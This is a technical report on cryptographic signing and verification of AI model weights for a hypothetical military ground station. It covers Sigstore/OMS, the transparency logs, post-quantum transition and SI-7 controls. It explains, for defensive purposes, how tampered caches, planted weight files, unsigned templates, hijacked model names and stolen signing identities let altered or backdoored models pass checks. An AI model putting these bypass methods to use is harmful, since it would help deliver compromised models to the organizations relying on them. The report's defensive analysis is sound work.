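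Before version 1.0.1, a bug could cause the command-line program to report success and return a success exit code after a failed verification. An automated deployment that relied on that exit code would have installed a tampered model. The station's acceptance test should therefore include a deliberately altered model that the software has to reject.

### Where a successful check can mislead

Even when the software works correctly, its success message covers only what the user asked it to check. For example, if the list of ignored paths contains a directory, the library skips everything inside, including files added after signing. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which paths the signer ignored, and the verifier can skip the same ones automatically. This is convenient, but the recipient then accepts the signer's exclusions, perhaps without reading them.

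In the example, the contractor excluded `cache` as harmless. Some programs store a compiled version of the model in such a directory and load it on later runs to start faster. An attacker who replaces the compiled version controls the model's output, while the signed weights remain intact and verification succeeds. The station should keep the cache somewhere only the loading program can write to, or delete it before each start. The default exclusion of Git's files carries a smaller risk. A `.git` directory can contain scripts that Git runs on certain commands, so an attacker could hide one in the `.git` directory of a copied model. IBM's and Red Hat's instructions both sensibly leave Git's files out of the signature, but the station doesn't need to receive them.

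The same gap exists when a producer signs the weights but not the accompanying files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through unsigned templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent this attack.

The option to accept unsigned extra files is useful when people add documents to a model as it is passed along. ralphbean's proposed layouts, for example, put scan reports and test results beside the weights. But the option also admits planted files, which can do harm even if they are not programs. Some loading software looks for several weight formats in a fixed order of preference, so an attacker can add a second weight file in the preferred format and leave the signed one untouched. A recipient who expects a test report can instead exclude that one file by name or keep reports in a separate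 directory.

Verification can also succeed with the wrong signer. Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can sign a model through Sigstore's public service, and the signature will be cryptographically valid. The library therefore requires the user to specify the expected identity and login provider, for which there are "no sensible defaults" according to its documentation. A script defeats this check if it reads the identity from the signature bundle and passes it to the verifier as the expected one. The verifier then accepts any valid signature, including an attacker's. Similarly, the published commands for certificate-based verification take a trusted certificate chain but no signer's name, so someone who trusts a company-wide root may accept a signature from any department with a signing certificate under it.

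The source of the trusted certificate also matters. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the hash of the verification tool when installing it, in case of tampering. But the instructions for NVIDIA's own certificate only involve downloading it from the company's catalogue server. An attacker who controlled that server could replace the certificate, model and signature together, so a careful user would confirm the certificate's fingerprint (its hash) through a separate source.

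### Checking the copy that runs

A user may verify one copy of a model and run another. This happens with NVIDIA's NIM containers, which package a model with the software that runs it. A container downloads its own model files and compares them with checksums. To check the signature using the procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users look up the model version in the container's manifest, download that version again into a separate directory, and verify the new copy.

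NVIDIA reasonably describes the two checks as complementary, but the signature check does not cover the files that the container has loaded. If an attacker had altered both those files and the checksums in the container's manifest, the fresh download would still pass the signature check. To detect this, the user could run the signature check on the container's model directory or compare the hashes of the two copies.

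An attacker with access to the disk can also change the files after verification but before the program loads them. CoSAI recommends verifying right after download and again as close as possible to use, ideally just before the software reads the model into memory. Making the files read-only before the check also helps, provided the attacker cannot make them writable again.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check into the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. It uses the same three layers as OMS but hashes the model as it arrives in GPU memory, so it can detect tampering on disk after an earlier check. Gan and Ghodsi built it partly for speed. Hashing GPT-2 XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the algorithm. Sentry authenticated models up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline. It can also produce a separate digest for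 each layer, which would show which parts of a model a fine-tuning run had changed. The design assumes that the machine running the check is secure, and producers have to sign with Sentry before users can benefit.

The copy that runs may also be a compressed derivative that the original producer never signed. People who run language models on their own computers often use compressed files in the GGUF format, usually made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained weights. They examined one file from each to see whether the publisher had recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get the same bytes.

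None of the 198 had a file or model card (the document that describes a model) that recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the compression program. Only 19 cards gave the program's release number. This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. A verifier can still reproduce some files by trying likely settings until the hashes match, as Liu and Tsai did for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs.

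Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files in the trial from the information on the cards. They then supplied two missing details: whether the compiler merges a multiplication and the following addition into a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice, and, for some models, the exact compression level of each tensor. With both details, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, and five of eight on ARM processors.

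The software version and the obvious settings may therefore not be enough for the ground station to repeat the hypothetical contractor's compression. Unless the contractor also records how it built the compression program, a correct rerun can produce different bytes and look like tampering. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on the compressed file cannot replace the rerun, because it does not link the file to the signed original.

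### Other claims a producer could sign

OMS signatures currently cover a list of files, but an in-toto predicate can hold almost any structured information. The library's README mentions the idea of storing model cards there. Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional annotations section, to be supported later, which could include training data sources, model version, hardware and compliance attributes.

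CoSAI sets out a broader scheme, in which producers sign claims and consumers decide whose claims to believe. It distinguishes three kinds:

- Integrity claims give the digest of a model.
- Provenance claims describe the process and inputs that produced it.
- Property claims attribute some quality to it, such as a score on a benchmark.

Each claim includes its signer's identity. If the ground station's operators later find that the contractor signed a false test score, they know whom to hold responsible and can stop trusting that signer.

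CoSAI expects organizations to adopt the scheme in stages. They first sign each model as a single unit, then link signatures so that a derived model points back to its sources, and finally add structured claims that software can check against a policy. The policy can also cover matters outside the signature, such as rejecting every model saved in pickle, a Python format that can run code on loading. At the first stage, the ground station could confirm that the delivery came from the contractor. At the second, it could follow the chain back to the research group's release. Partners will reach these stages at different times, and CoSAI warns that systems must handle models whose sources have only basic signatures.

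The paper overstates one benefit of signing when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if a model fails. A valid signature might help a producer if someone later altered the model, but it would also help prove that the producer released a faulty model.

Proposals differ on where the extra claims should go. CoSAI suggests that a model card could become a new field in the OMS statement. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the project's discussion page, ralphbean argues against expanding the OMS predicate with information that separate attestations can represent better. The main reason is that scans, audits and test results continue to arrive after release, and if the model's signature covered them, each addition would invalidate it.

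Suppose the contractor signs the vehicle model in March and an independent laboratory tests it in May. To add the test result to the OMS statement, the contractor would need to sign again, and the result would carry the contractor's signature instead of the laboratory's. With a separate attestation, the laboratory signs its own result and refers to the model by its root hash. This seems better when evidence comes from several parties, and CoSAI also allows others to add claims as separate attestations.

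Separate files are easier to remove, however, because someone could delete the laboratory's report without affecting the model's signature. To address this, ralphbean says recipients should have a policy of requiring certain attestations from certain signers. The ground station would then notice if the laboratory's report were missing, but not if an unfavourable report it had never expected were removed. It should therefore also ask the laboratory directly for everything the laboratory has issued on that digest.

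Verification software may also ignore an added field. Under the in-toto parsing rules, as SLSA summarizes them for build records, software must ignore fields it does not recognize unless the specification provides otherwise. If OMS fields follow the same rule, a contractor could add a signed note that the model is unfit for night imagery, and an older verifier would report success without displaying the note. Until the station's software can act on such restrictions, they also need to appear in the delivery documents.

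### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the largest documented user of the format. It has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major model hub to offer cryptographic signing. Signed models have a badge on the website, and users can list them with a command. NVIDIA said in its announcement that it signs all of these models, but in its secure development documentation it says only that it has "started signing" and treats complete coverage as an eventual goal. Both statements could be true if the goal includes other publishers' models or older versions, but the wording does not make this clear. A buyer should check that the particular version it intends to use is signed.

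NVIDIA signs NGC models just before publication. Its example of a signed model is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that Meta approved them or that nobody changed them between training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing a model right after training and again at publication, to give an insider less opportunity to make such changes.

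IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental and warns of possible breaking changes. Its instructions handle the signer's identity well by naming the IBM account that must have signed the model and the login service that must have confirmed that account, so a valid signature from any other account fails. Users also have to download the large weight files in full and leave the directory unchanged.

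Model hubs could bring signing to many more publishers. In April 2025, Google planned to build the library into the upload process of model hubs, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* named Hugging Face and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data and models, as candidates. A hub could check a signature when a model arrives, or sign an unsigned model itself. These plans are not evidence that Kaggle offers signing to its users. Hugging Face had no such feature by December 2025, according to ralphbean, although the OMS project had it on its roadmap. Publishers can still upload a signature file there with their models.

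A signature that a hub adds when a model is uploaded proves less than the producer's own signature. It protects the model from later changes on the hub and on the way to the user. But if an attacker has taken over a publisher's account, the hub will sign the attacker's upload too.

Much less is documented about who verifies model signatures. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* says that the signing tools leave it to users to enforce verification, and introduces an add-on that enforces it in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of computers. The add-on verifies a program's model before the program starts, and blocks the program if verification fails. It checks only programs that have a certain label when they are created. If an administrator forgets the label, the program runs unchecked, and adding the label later has no effect until the system recreates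 the program's container group. The developers described the add-on as an early, alpha-quality proof of concept, so a federal system would need its own safeguards around it.

### Measured signing rates

NVIDIA's and IBM's announcements don't give the share of all published models that are signed. Two recent counts of signed commits (changes that programmers record in Git) offer a rough comparison from ordinary software. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* covers a sample from selected projects, and *Claimed or Attested?* covers a far larger collection of public code.

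| Study | What it counted | Commits | Share signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) | Correct signatures, all commits | 869,437 | 33.27% |
| Same study | Correct signatures, commits that users pushed themselves | 399,520 | 9.65% |
| *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) | Commits carrying a signature | 5,866,595,698 | 17.59% |

The first study covered commits from April 2020 to the end of 2024. Its two rates differ so much because GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. When the researchers removed those commits and the ones from automated accounts, the number of correctly signed commits fell from 289,308 to 38,586, so automation accounted for about 87% of the correct signatures. Fewer than a fifth of the contributors had signed anything, and the proportion was highest in security projects.

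The 2026 count is broader but less strict, since its headline rate includes every commit that carries a signature, whether or not the signature is correct. Nearly 99% of the signatures used PGP, a long-established system in which people manage their own keys. The category that includes Sigstore had 224,639 signatures, or 0.02% of the signed commits, mostly from recent years. Signed commits come disproportionately from security-conscious and prominent developers, so the overall rate is a poor guide to a typical project.

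Neither rate applies directly to models, because a programmer may commit small changes many times a day, while model releases are rarer and take more preparation. Automation would probably have a similar effect on models, though. If a large hub began signing every upload, the proportion of signed models could jump within months, even if the number of producers who sign their own work and the number of users who verify signatures stayed the same.

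## Keys, identities and logs: Sigstore and the alternatives

A signature on a model is only as trustworthy as the link between the signing key and the signer. If the ground station accepts a stranger's key as the contractor's, it will also accept models the stranger signs. The OMS format supports several ways to link a key to a signer. Sigstore recommends its own public service as the default for every machine-learning pipeline, but organizations with stricter requirements can manage keys and certificates themselves.

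### Keyless signing

Sigstore calls its default method keyless signing, although it does use a key. The key exists for only one signing session, so the signer has nothing to store or lose afterwards. Two services make this possible. Fulcio is a certificate authority, which issues certificates that link public keys to names. Rekor is a public log of signatures. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe the process, which for an engineer at the contractor would go as follows:

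1. The engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider issues an identity token, a short signed message that names the account.
2. The signing software creates a key pair in memory and sends Fulcio the public key and the token.
3. Fulcio checks the token and prepares a certificate that links the public key to the account. It enters the certificate in a public certificate log, adds the log's signed receipt, and returns the result. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
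4. The software signs the model's manifest and discards the private key, which never reaches the disk.
5. The software sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry to its log and returns a signed timestamp.

An automated build can go through the same steps without a person. The build platform confirms the running job's identity, and the certificate names that job. For GitHub, the name is a web address that includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch.

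When the model arrives, the station's software checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected account and provider, and that it appears in the certificate log. The software then checks the signature with the public key in the certificate and compares Rekor's timestamp with the certificate's lifetime. If the certificate was valid from 09:00 to 09:10 and Rekor recorded the signature at 09:02, the signature passes, even if the station checks it three years later. Someone who recovered the private key the next day could not use it to make a signature that passes, because Rekor's timestamp would fall outside the ten minutes.

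Rekor also supplies a proof of inclusion, which shows that the log contains the entry. The log is a Merkle tree with signing records at the bottom, and the proof works like the one for a shard of a weight file. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 neighbouring digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Rekor signs the root, so the verifier can check that the root is genuine. The producer can ship the proof with the model so that the recipient doesn't have to query the log.

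### What the log prevents and what it only reveals

The logs make secret signing difficult. A careful verifier rejects certificates and signatures that are missing from them, so an attacker who wants the ground station to accept a model has to leave a public record. Deleting or rewriting old entries is also hard to hide because it changes the root of the tree. A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to the station and another to everyone else. Monitors, programs that repeatedly download and check the log, can catch this by comparing the roots they have received.

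The logs do not stop the wrong person from signing. If someone steals the engineer's login, Fulcio issues a certificate, Rekor records the signature, and the station's check succeeds. The engineer can discover the theft from an unfamiliar entry under the same account name, but has to check the log to see it. Fulcio does not monitor its certificate log for unauthorized certificates, and Sigstore leaves that to users. It warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor itself may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

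Sigstore provides a tool for this, rekor-monitor, which runs on GitHub's build service. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to make it ready for production, including support for version 2 of the Rekor log. According to Sigstore's threat model, the tool can search for identities in only one type of log entry and needs an exact match. OMS signatures use a DSSE envelope and may appear as another type, so the contractor should sign a harmless test model and confirm that the monitor raises an alert. The contractor also needs a list of its own releases to compare with the log, since an unauthorized entry made during a busy week could otherwise look normal.

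Monitoring also takes time. If the monitor runs every hour and the contractor needs three hours to react, a forged release can circulate for four hours before anyone warns the recipients. The ground station receives only a few models a year, so it can hold each one for several days and phone the contractor to ask whether the log entry is genuine.

The damage depends on which part of the system an attacker controls. The table summarizes the main cases from Sigstore's analysis.

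| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A signer's login account | Sign anything that account may sign | The signer may notice the log entries; the provider may restore the account |
| An identity provider | Sign as any account at that provider | Account owners may notice the log entries |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates for any identity | The certificates appear in the log; Sigstore can revoke trust in Fulcio's key |
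| Rekor | Make expired certificates look valid, or deny that genuine signatures exist | Monitors may detect deleted or conflicting entries |
| Sigstore's root of trust | Impersonate all of Sigstore's services | Monitors may detect it, but Sigstore's administrators cannot recover without regaining the root |

The root of trust is the set of keys used to authenticate all the others. Five people from different companies and universities hold these root keys offline, and Sigstore describes a scheme in which three of the five must sign any change. An attacker would therefore need three of the keys, and is far more likely to get in by stealing a single password.

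Publishing every signature is a drawback for defence work. Anyone can read an entry in the public log, nobody can remove it, and its certificate names the account that signed. An observer could learn how often a contractor releases models and who signs them, even if the models stay secret.

### Keys and certificates under an organization's own control

The simplest alternative is a long-lived key pair, which needs no outside service. The contractor creates it once, gives the ground station the public key in person, and signs every model with the private key. However, the example commands in Sigstore's instructions write the private key to an unencrypted file, and anyone who copies that file can sign as the contractor for as long as the station trusts the key. Recovering from a theft is also difficult because, without a trusted timestamp, the thief can backdate a new signature to before the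 theft. The station can then no longer rely on any of the old signatures by themselves.

An organization that runs its own certificate authority can replace individual keys without visiting every recipient. The station trusts one root certificate, which the authority uses to certify the keys of particular employees or build servers. When an employee leaves, the authority adds that person's certificate to a signed revocation list. The station must obtain current lists and check the signer's name as well as the root. The agency decides which certificates to approve under SI-7(15), the code authentication enhancement.

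Either kind of key can be stored in a hardware device, such as a smart card or a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant unit for keeping keys). The Sigstore library communicates with these devices through PKCS #11, a standard interface that most of them support. The signing software sends the device a small piece of data instead of the weights, so even a 140 GB model doesn't burden it. The device then returns a signature without releasing the private key.

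The user selects the key with a text address that identifies the hardware device and the key, and supplies a PIN in the address or from a file. The file is better because shells and build logs often save whole commands. The device prevents an attacker from copying the key, but malware on the signing computer may still be able to request signatures while the device is unlocked. Requiring a physical touch or a second employee's approval for each signature reduces this risk, and the delay is minor for a contractor that releases four models a year.

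An organization can also run its own Sigstore instance, with a private Fulcio, Rekor and certificate log. The library connects to it through a configuration file that lists the servers and the trust root. Employees log in with their organization accounts, and the organization's release history stays off the public log. But the same administrators may control the certificate authority, the log and the monitors, which would let them alter the record. The contractor's private log would be more convincing if the ground station's agency regularly saved signed roots from it and checked that later versions still contained the old entries.

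| Method | What the recipient relies on | What the signer must protect | Main task after a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | One public key | The private key, for years | Replace the key and re-examine every signature |
| Own certificate authority | A root certificate and the signer's name | The authority's keys and each signer's key | Revoke the certificate and distribute the list |
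| Public Sigstore | Sigstore's trust root and the login provider | The login account | Secure the account and find the false log entries |
| Private Sigstore | A private trust root and login provider | The accounts, servers and root keys | The same, using the private log |

Public Sigstore is a sensible choice for openly released weights, since strangers can verify them without getting a key in advance. A key stored in hardware, with a certificate from an authority the military customer already trusts, is probably better for the contractor's deliveries, because that customer is known in advance and gains little from a public record.

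### Classified and disconnected networks

A ground station on a classified network cannot contact Fulcio or Rekor, but it can still verify a model signed through them. Most of the checks are local calculations on the model, the signature bundle and a few trusted public keys. Obtaining those keys and keeping them current is the difficult part.

Connected users normally get Sigstore's trusted keys and certificates through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing keys and software updates securely. The disconnected station needs a copy on removable media, including Fulcio's root certificate and the public keys of the logs. Anyone who replaced this copy could make any model pass verification, so it needs more protection than the models. It should come in a separate delivery, because a courier who carried both the models and the keys could replace both. Two people should also compare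 the copy's hash with a value they received by another route.

The library's option for private instances may also work here. It reads the trust root from a configuration file, and Sigstore publishes an example file for its public service. Before the first delivery, the contractor should test the whole procedure on a computer with no network connection, because verification software that downloads something in the office without anyone noticing will fail at the station.

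It makes sense to verify the model twice. A connected computer at the transfer point can query the logs and look for recent warnings about the signer. After the transfer, a computer inside the network repeats every check that works offline, including comparing file hashes. The second check catches changes made during the transfer, such as those made by malware on the transfer computer.

If the station's staff fine-tune the vehicle model on classified pictures inside the closed network, they need to sign the result without any public service. *Why you can't use Sigstore without Sigstore* separates two jobs that Rekor does, which are recording when a signature existed and publishing it. An internal time-stamping authority can do the first. It receives the digest of a signature, adds the current time, and signs the two together, as the RFC 3161 standard specifies. The station could then use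 certificates from an internal authority and still accept old signatures after those certificates expire, but it would have no public record of them.

The operator of the time source must keep its clock accurate and protect it from the people whose signatures it dates. According to Sigstore's security model, even Rekor's operator could fake timestamps fairly easily over short periods, because little evidence against them would have accumulated in the log. Inside a closed network, where one team may run everything, a separate administrator for the time-stamping server is a useful precaution.

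Revocation is harder. TUF can mark a key as compromised from a certain time, so that earlier signatures remain valid, and can detect when an attacker withholds newer key data, but both functions depend on regular updates. If the station imports key data every 30 days and the owner of a stolen key takes 10 days to notice the theft, the station may trust the thief's signatures for 40 days. The contractor therefore needs an emergency contact at the station who can remove a key by hand.

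The station should also keep a list of digests that it refuses to load, whoever signed them. This is especially important for keyless signatures, because the thief's old signatures still verify after the engineer recovers a stolen account, as they were made while their certificates were valid. Blocking the digests of the bad models stops only those models, whereas revoking trust in Fulcio would be disproportionate.

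### Valid signatures on bad models

Two-factor login reduces the risk of a stolen account, and Sigstore recommends it for every signer. But the login protocol doesn't let Sigstore check whether an account uses it. The ground station can't determine this from the certificate either, so the contract has to require two-factor login.

A compromised build pipeline is harder to detect than a stolen account. Suppose an attacker gains access to the contractor's repository and changes the script that compresses the vehicle model. The next scheduled release runs on the right server, under the right identity, at the expected time. The log shows one new entry, which the contractor expected, so the monitor raises no alarm. Sigstore's launch post for version 1.0 presents the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name, but this works only if the insider's signature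 can be distinguished from legitimate ones.

The contractor can make such an attack harder by requiring a second person to approve changes to the build scripts and by keeping the signing step separate from training and compression. Repeating the compression on another computer may also expose the change, if the contractor has recorded the build settings well enough for the result to match. A hardware key does not protect against this attack, because the compromised pipeline has permission to use it.

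Sometimes a model arrives with a valid signature from a signer the station did not expect. The contractor may have merged with another company, moved its code to a new repository or changed its email addresses, or an attacker may have taken over the distribution site and signed with their own account. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the same situation for Python packages, where signed publishing records let users notice that a project's new releases come from a different publisher. Users cannot tell from the change alone whether the project intended it.

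An operator under pressure to install an update may change the expected identity to match the new signature. It is safer for the contractor to announce a new signing identity before the first delivery that uses it, in a notice signed under the old identity and confirmed by the contracting office. If an attacker has stolen the old identity, only the contracting office's confirmation is evidence that the notice is genuine.

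Model names can also change hands. On Hugging Face, a model's full name combines its author's name with the model's own name, and many programs fetch models by that full name alone. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that after an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old full name, and programs that still use that name will download it.

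Some cloud providers' model catalogues also retrieved models by name, so the problem extends beyond individual users. The researchers informed Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but still consider the core issue a threat to any organization that relies on model names. They warn that an attacker could run code on systems that load the replacement model.

The contractor's simplest protection is to keep its own copy of the research group's weights and refer to them by digest. A signature also helps if the contractor's software requires one from the research group, because the new owner of the name cannot log in to the group's signing account. It doesn't help if the software accepts unsigned models, because the new owner can leave out the signature file.

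A signing identity can also pass to someone else. If the research group lets its internet domain expire, the domain's next owner may be able to log in with the same email address. A build identity that contains a GitHub account name carries a similar risk. Fulcio's certificates for GitHub builds also include numeric identifiers for the repository and its owner, which a new holder of the account name would not inherit, but the library's documented verification command checks only the identity and the login provider. The contractor should therefore remove an identity from its trusted signers when it no longer expects new models from that identity.

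### Elliptic-curve keys and post-quantum deadlines

Even a well-protected key becomes unsafe if its algorithm is broken. The library's instructions use P-256 elliptic-curve keys, whose security depends on how hard it is to calculate the private key from the public one. The best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. A sufficiently large quantum computer could find the key in a practical amount of time, but none exists yet.

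An attacker with a computer that can break elliptic-curve keys could sign new models under any long-lived key of that type that recipients still trust. Breaking the key from a single keyless session would be less useful, because its certificate has expired. The keys of Fulcio, the logs and the root of trust would be better targets because they last much longer. The National Security Agency calls this kind of threat "trust now, exploit later" in its 1 October announcement (NSA, 2026). The station is exposed if it goes into service in 2027 with a verification key that nobody can replace and that is still in use when such a computer arrives.

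An executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), brought forward the earlier target of 2035 for moving sensitive federal systems to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist quantum computers. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, high-value and high-impact systems must adopt post-quantum methods for establishing shared encryption keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031.

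*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies which NIST standards are vulnerable and what should replace them. According to Ivezic's summary in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the report deprecates elliptic-curve algorithms and RSA, another older signature method, at all approved key sizes after 2030. NIST uses "deprecated" to mean that an agency may still use an algorithm but has to accept the risk.

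National security systems have an earlier deadline. New commercial products for them must be capable of supporting post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027, and older equipment that cannot support them is due to leave service by 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the 2027 requirement more strictly, as a requirement to use the algorithms, but the NSA's wording is "capable of supporting". The contractor should therefore ask the customer whether a model delivered in 2027 already needs a post-quantum signature.

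CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms, includes two kinds of post-quantum signature. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions, and CNSA 2.0 allows them for signing software and firmware. NIST has also standardized SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that CNSA 2.0 leaves out.

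| Algorithm | Basis | Public key | Signature | In CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | no |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | yes |
| LMS, about a million signatures per key | Hash functions | 56 bytes | about 1,800 bytes | yes, for software and firmware |
| SLH-DSA-256s | Hash functions | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | no |

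The larger signatures matter for small devices and busy websites, but even 30 KB is trivial next to a weight file. A more serious drawback of LMS is that the signer must never use the same one-time key twice, because two signatures from one of them can help an attacker forge a third. Restoring a signing server from an old backup could cause such reuse, though hardware that keeps its own count reduces the danger. Each LMS key contains a fixed number of one-time keys, but a million signatures are far more than any model publisher is likely to need.

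Version 1.1.1 of the Sigstore library cannot yet meet these requirements, as far as its documentation shows. It accepts hardware keys only on the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, and its documentation lists no option for ML-DSA or a hash-based scheme. Adding a new key type to the library would not be enough for keyless signing, because the verifier also relies on signatures from Fulcio, the certificate log, Rekor and the root of trust, and an attacker could forge the weakest of them. Sigstore's threat model and security model contain no plan for changing these algorithms.

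In *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, Ivezic (2026) reports that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, found post-quantum key exchange already shipping in other products, while signatures lagged there too. In the meantime, the contractor could deliver an OMS signature and a separate ML-DSA signature, made with a validated cryptographic module, over a SHA-384 manifest. The station would need a second verification tool and a rule that both signatures must pass. Without that rule, an attacker who had broken elliptic-curve cryptography could omit the ML-DSA signature.

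### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from unreleased Claude models. One presents a quantum attack on the type of problem behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's standard for establishing encryption keys. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps the keys short. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but reduced its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

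A panel of cryptographers reviewed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG stands for Cryptography Incident Review Group. It gives the attack's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows much more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and reaches higher security levels by increasing *k*, which raises the exponent. At the sizes in the standard, the new attack is far slower than older ones. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of its cost against the smallest versions.

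CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It still recommends continuing to move to post-quantum algorithms, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The highest level for ML-DSA is ML-DSA-87, which CNSA 2.0 already requires.

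A hash-based signature pairs well with ML-DSA in model signing because a manifest already depends on a secure hash function, so the signature adds no new kind of mathematical assumption. If the station requires both signatures, an attacker who could solve only the lattice problems behind ML-DSA would not be able to forge a delivery.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. The day before, a joint statement from the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had called for faster upgrades but said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use, as Otto reports. Eight technology companies, including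 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the guidance.

In its 2 December release, NSA (2026) attributed part of the urgency to AI companies' discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use, but it did not name the systems. Chowdhary links this warning to the lattice papers, which the release does not mention. Those papers concern the newer standards, so they do not by themselves explain why officials want older algorithms replaced sooner.

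The NSA asked owners of national security systems to list where they use digital signatures and to prioritise equipment that they cannot easily update. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the full programme will take months or years, despite the word "immediate". The think tank recommends starting at once but not forcing new algorithms onto systems that cannot handle them. It also notes that approved products are in short supply, and that only 16 post-quantum implementations held a current federal validation certificate in September.

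### Re-signing an archive

Old models also need new signatures if people will continue to rely on them. Suppose the contractor has archived 200 model versions averaging 50 GB each, or 10 TB in all. CNSA 2.0 requires a longer digest than SHA-256, so the contractor has to read every file again to build new manifests. At 0.5 GB per second, that takes about five and a half hours. Deciding which old signatures to trust and updating every recipient will take much longer.

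R Street notes about the NSA's plan that an organization must set up new certificate authorities and roots of trust before it can issue new certificates. The contractor then has to deliver the new root to the ground station by a trusted route. If it protects that delivery only with an old elliptic-curve signature, the new system has the same weakness as the old one.

For each model, the contractor should verify the old signature and compare the files with the old manifest before computing and signing the new one. Otherwise, it could sign a file that changed in storage years ago. The contractor should also keep the old signature and its timestamp because they show when the files were originally signed, while the new signature shows only that the contractor still vouched for them at a later date.

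The contractor cannot re-sign the research group's weights in the group's name. If the group no longer exists, the contractor can sign a statement that it verified the group's signature on a given date. A future user then has to trust the contractor's check as well as the original signature.

This work has to be finished before anyone can break elliptic-curve keys, because after that an old signature will no longer distinguish a genuine model from a backdated forgery. As a quick interim measure, the contractor can collect all the old signature bundles in a Merkle tree and have a time-stamping authority sign the root with a post-quantum algorithm. That one signature proves that the entire set existed when the root was time-stamped. The tree relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which quantum computers weaken much less than they weaken elliptic curves. The contractor can re-sign individual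 models later, as customers need them.

Verifiers also have to change, and they may be the slowest part. NIST says earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to Pogorelec. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. The ground station therefore needs verification software that can accept new algorithms through an update, trusted keys that staff can replace, and a date after which the software rejects models that have only an elliptic-curve signature. The NSA also advises buyers to leave enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. This costs little when they order new equipment, but without it they may have to replace the hardware later.

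## Applying SI-7 to weight files

Even with sound keys and signatures, the ground station's operators have to decide which files to check, when to check them and what to do about a mismatch. SI-7 requires an organization to put these decisions in writing. Part (a) of the base control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to the software, firmware and information the organization specifies. Part (b) requires the organization to take the actions it has specified when the tools find such changes.

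An agency could fill in both blanks in SI-7 and still leave its model unprotected. If its list of what to check in part (a) includes only the operating system and applications, the control doesn't require checking the weights. If its response to unauthorized changes in part (b) is only to record the event, an altered model can keep running. Assessors test a system against the completed text, so the agency's entries matter at least as much as NIST's wording.

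A hash check detects every change, authorized or not, so the station also needs a record of approved versions. Settings that operators adjust in normal use, such as how confident the model must be before it reports a vehicle, belong in a file separate from the weights, with its own approval procedure. Otherwise every adjustment sets off an alarm, and staff learn to ignore them.

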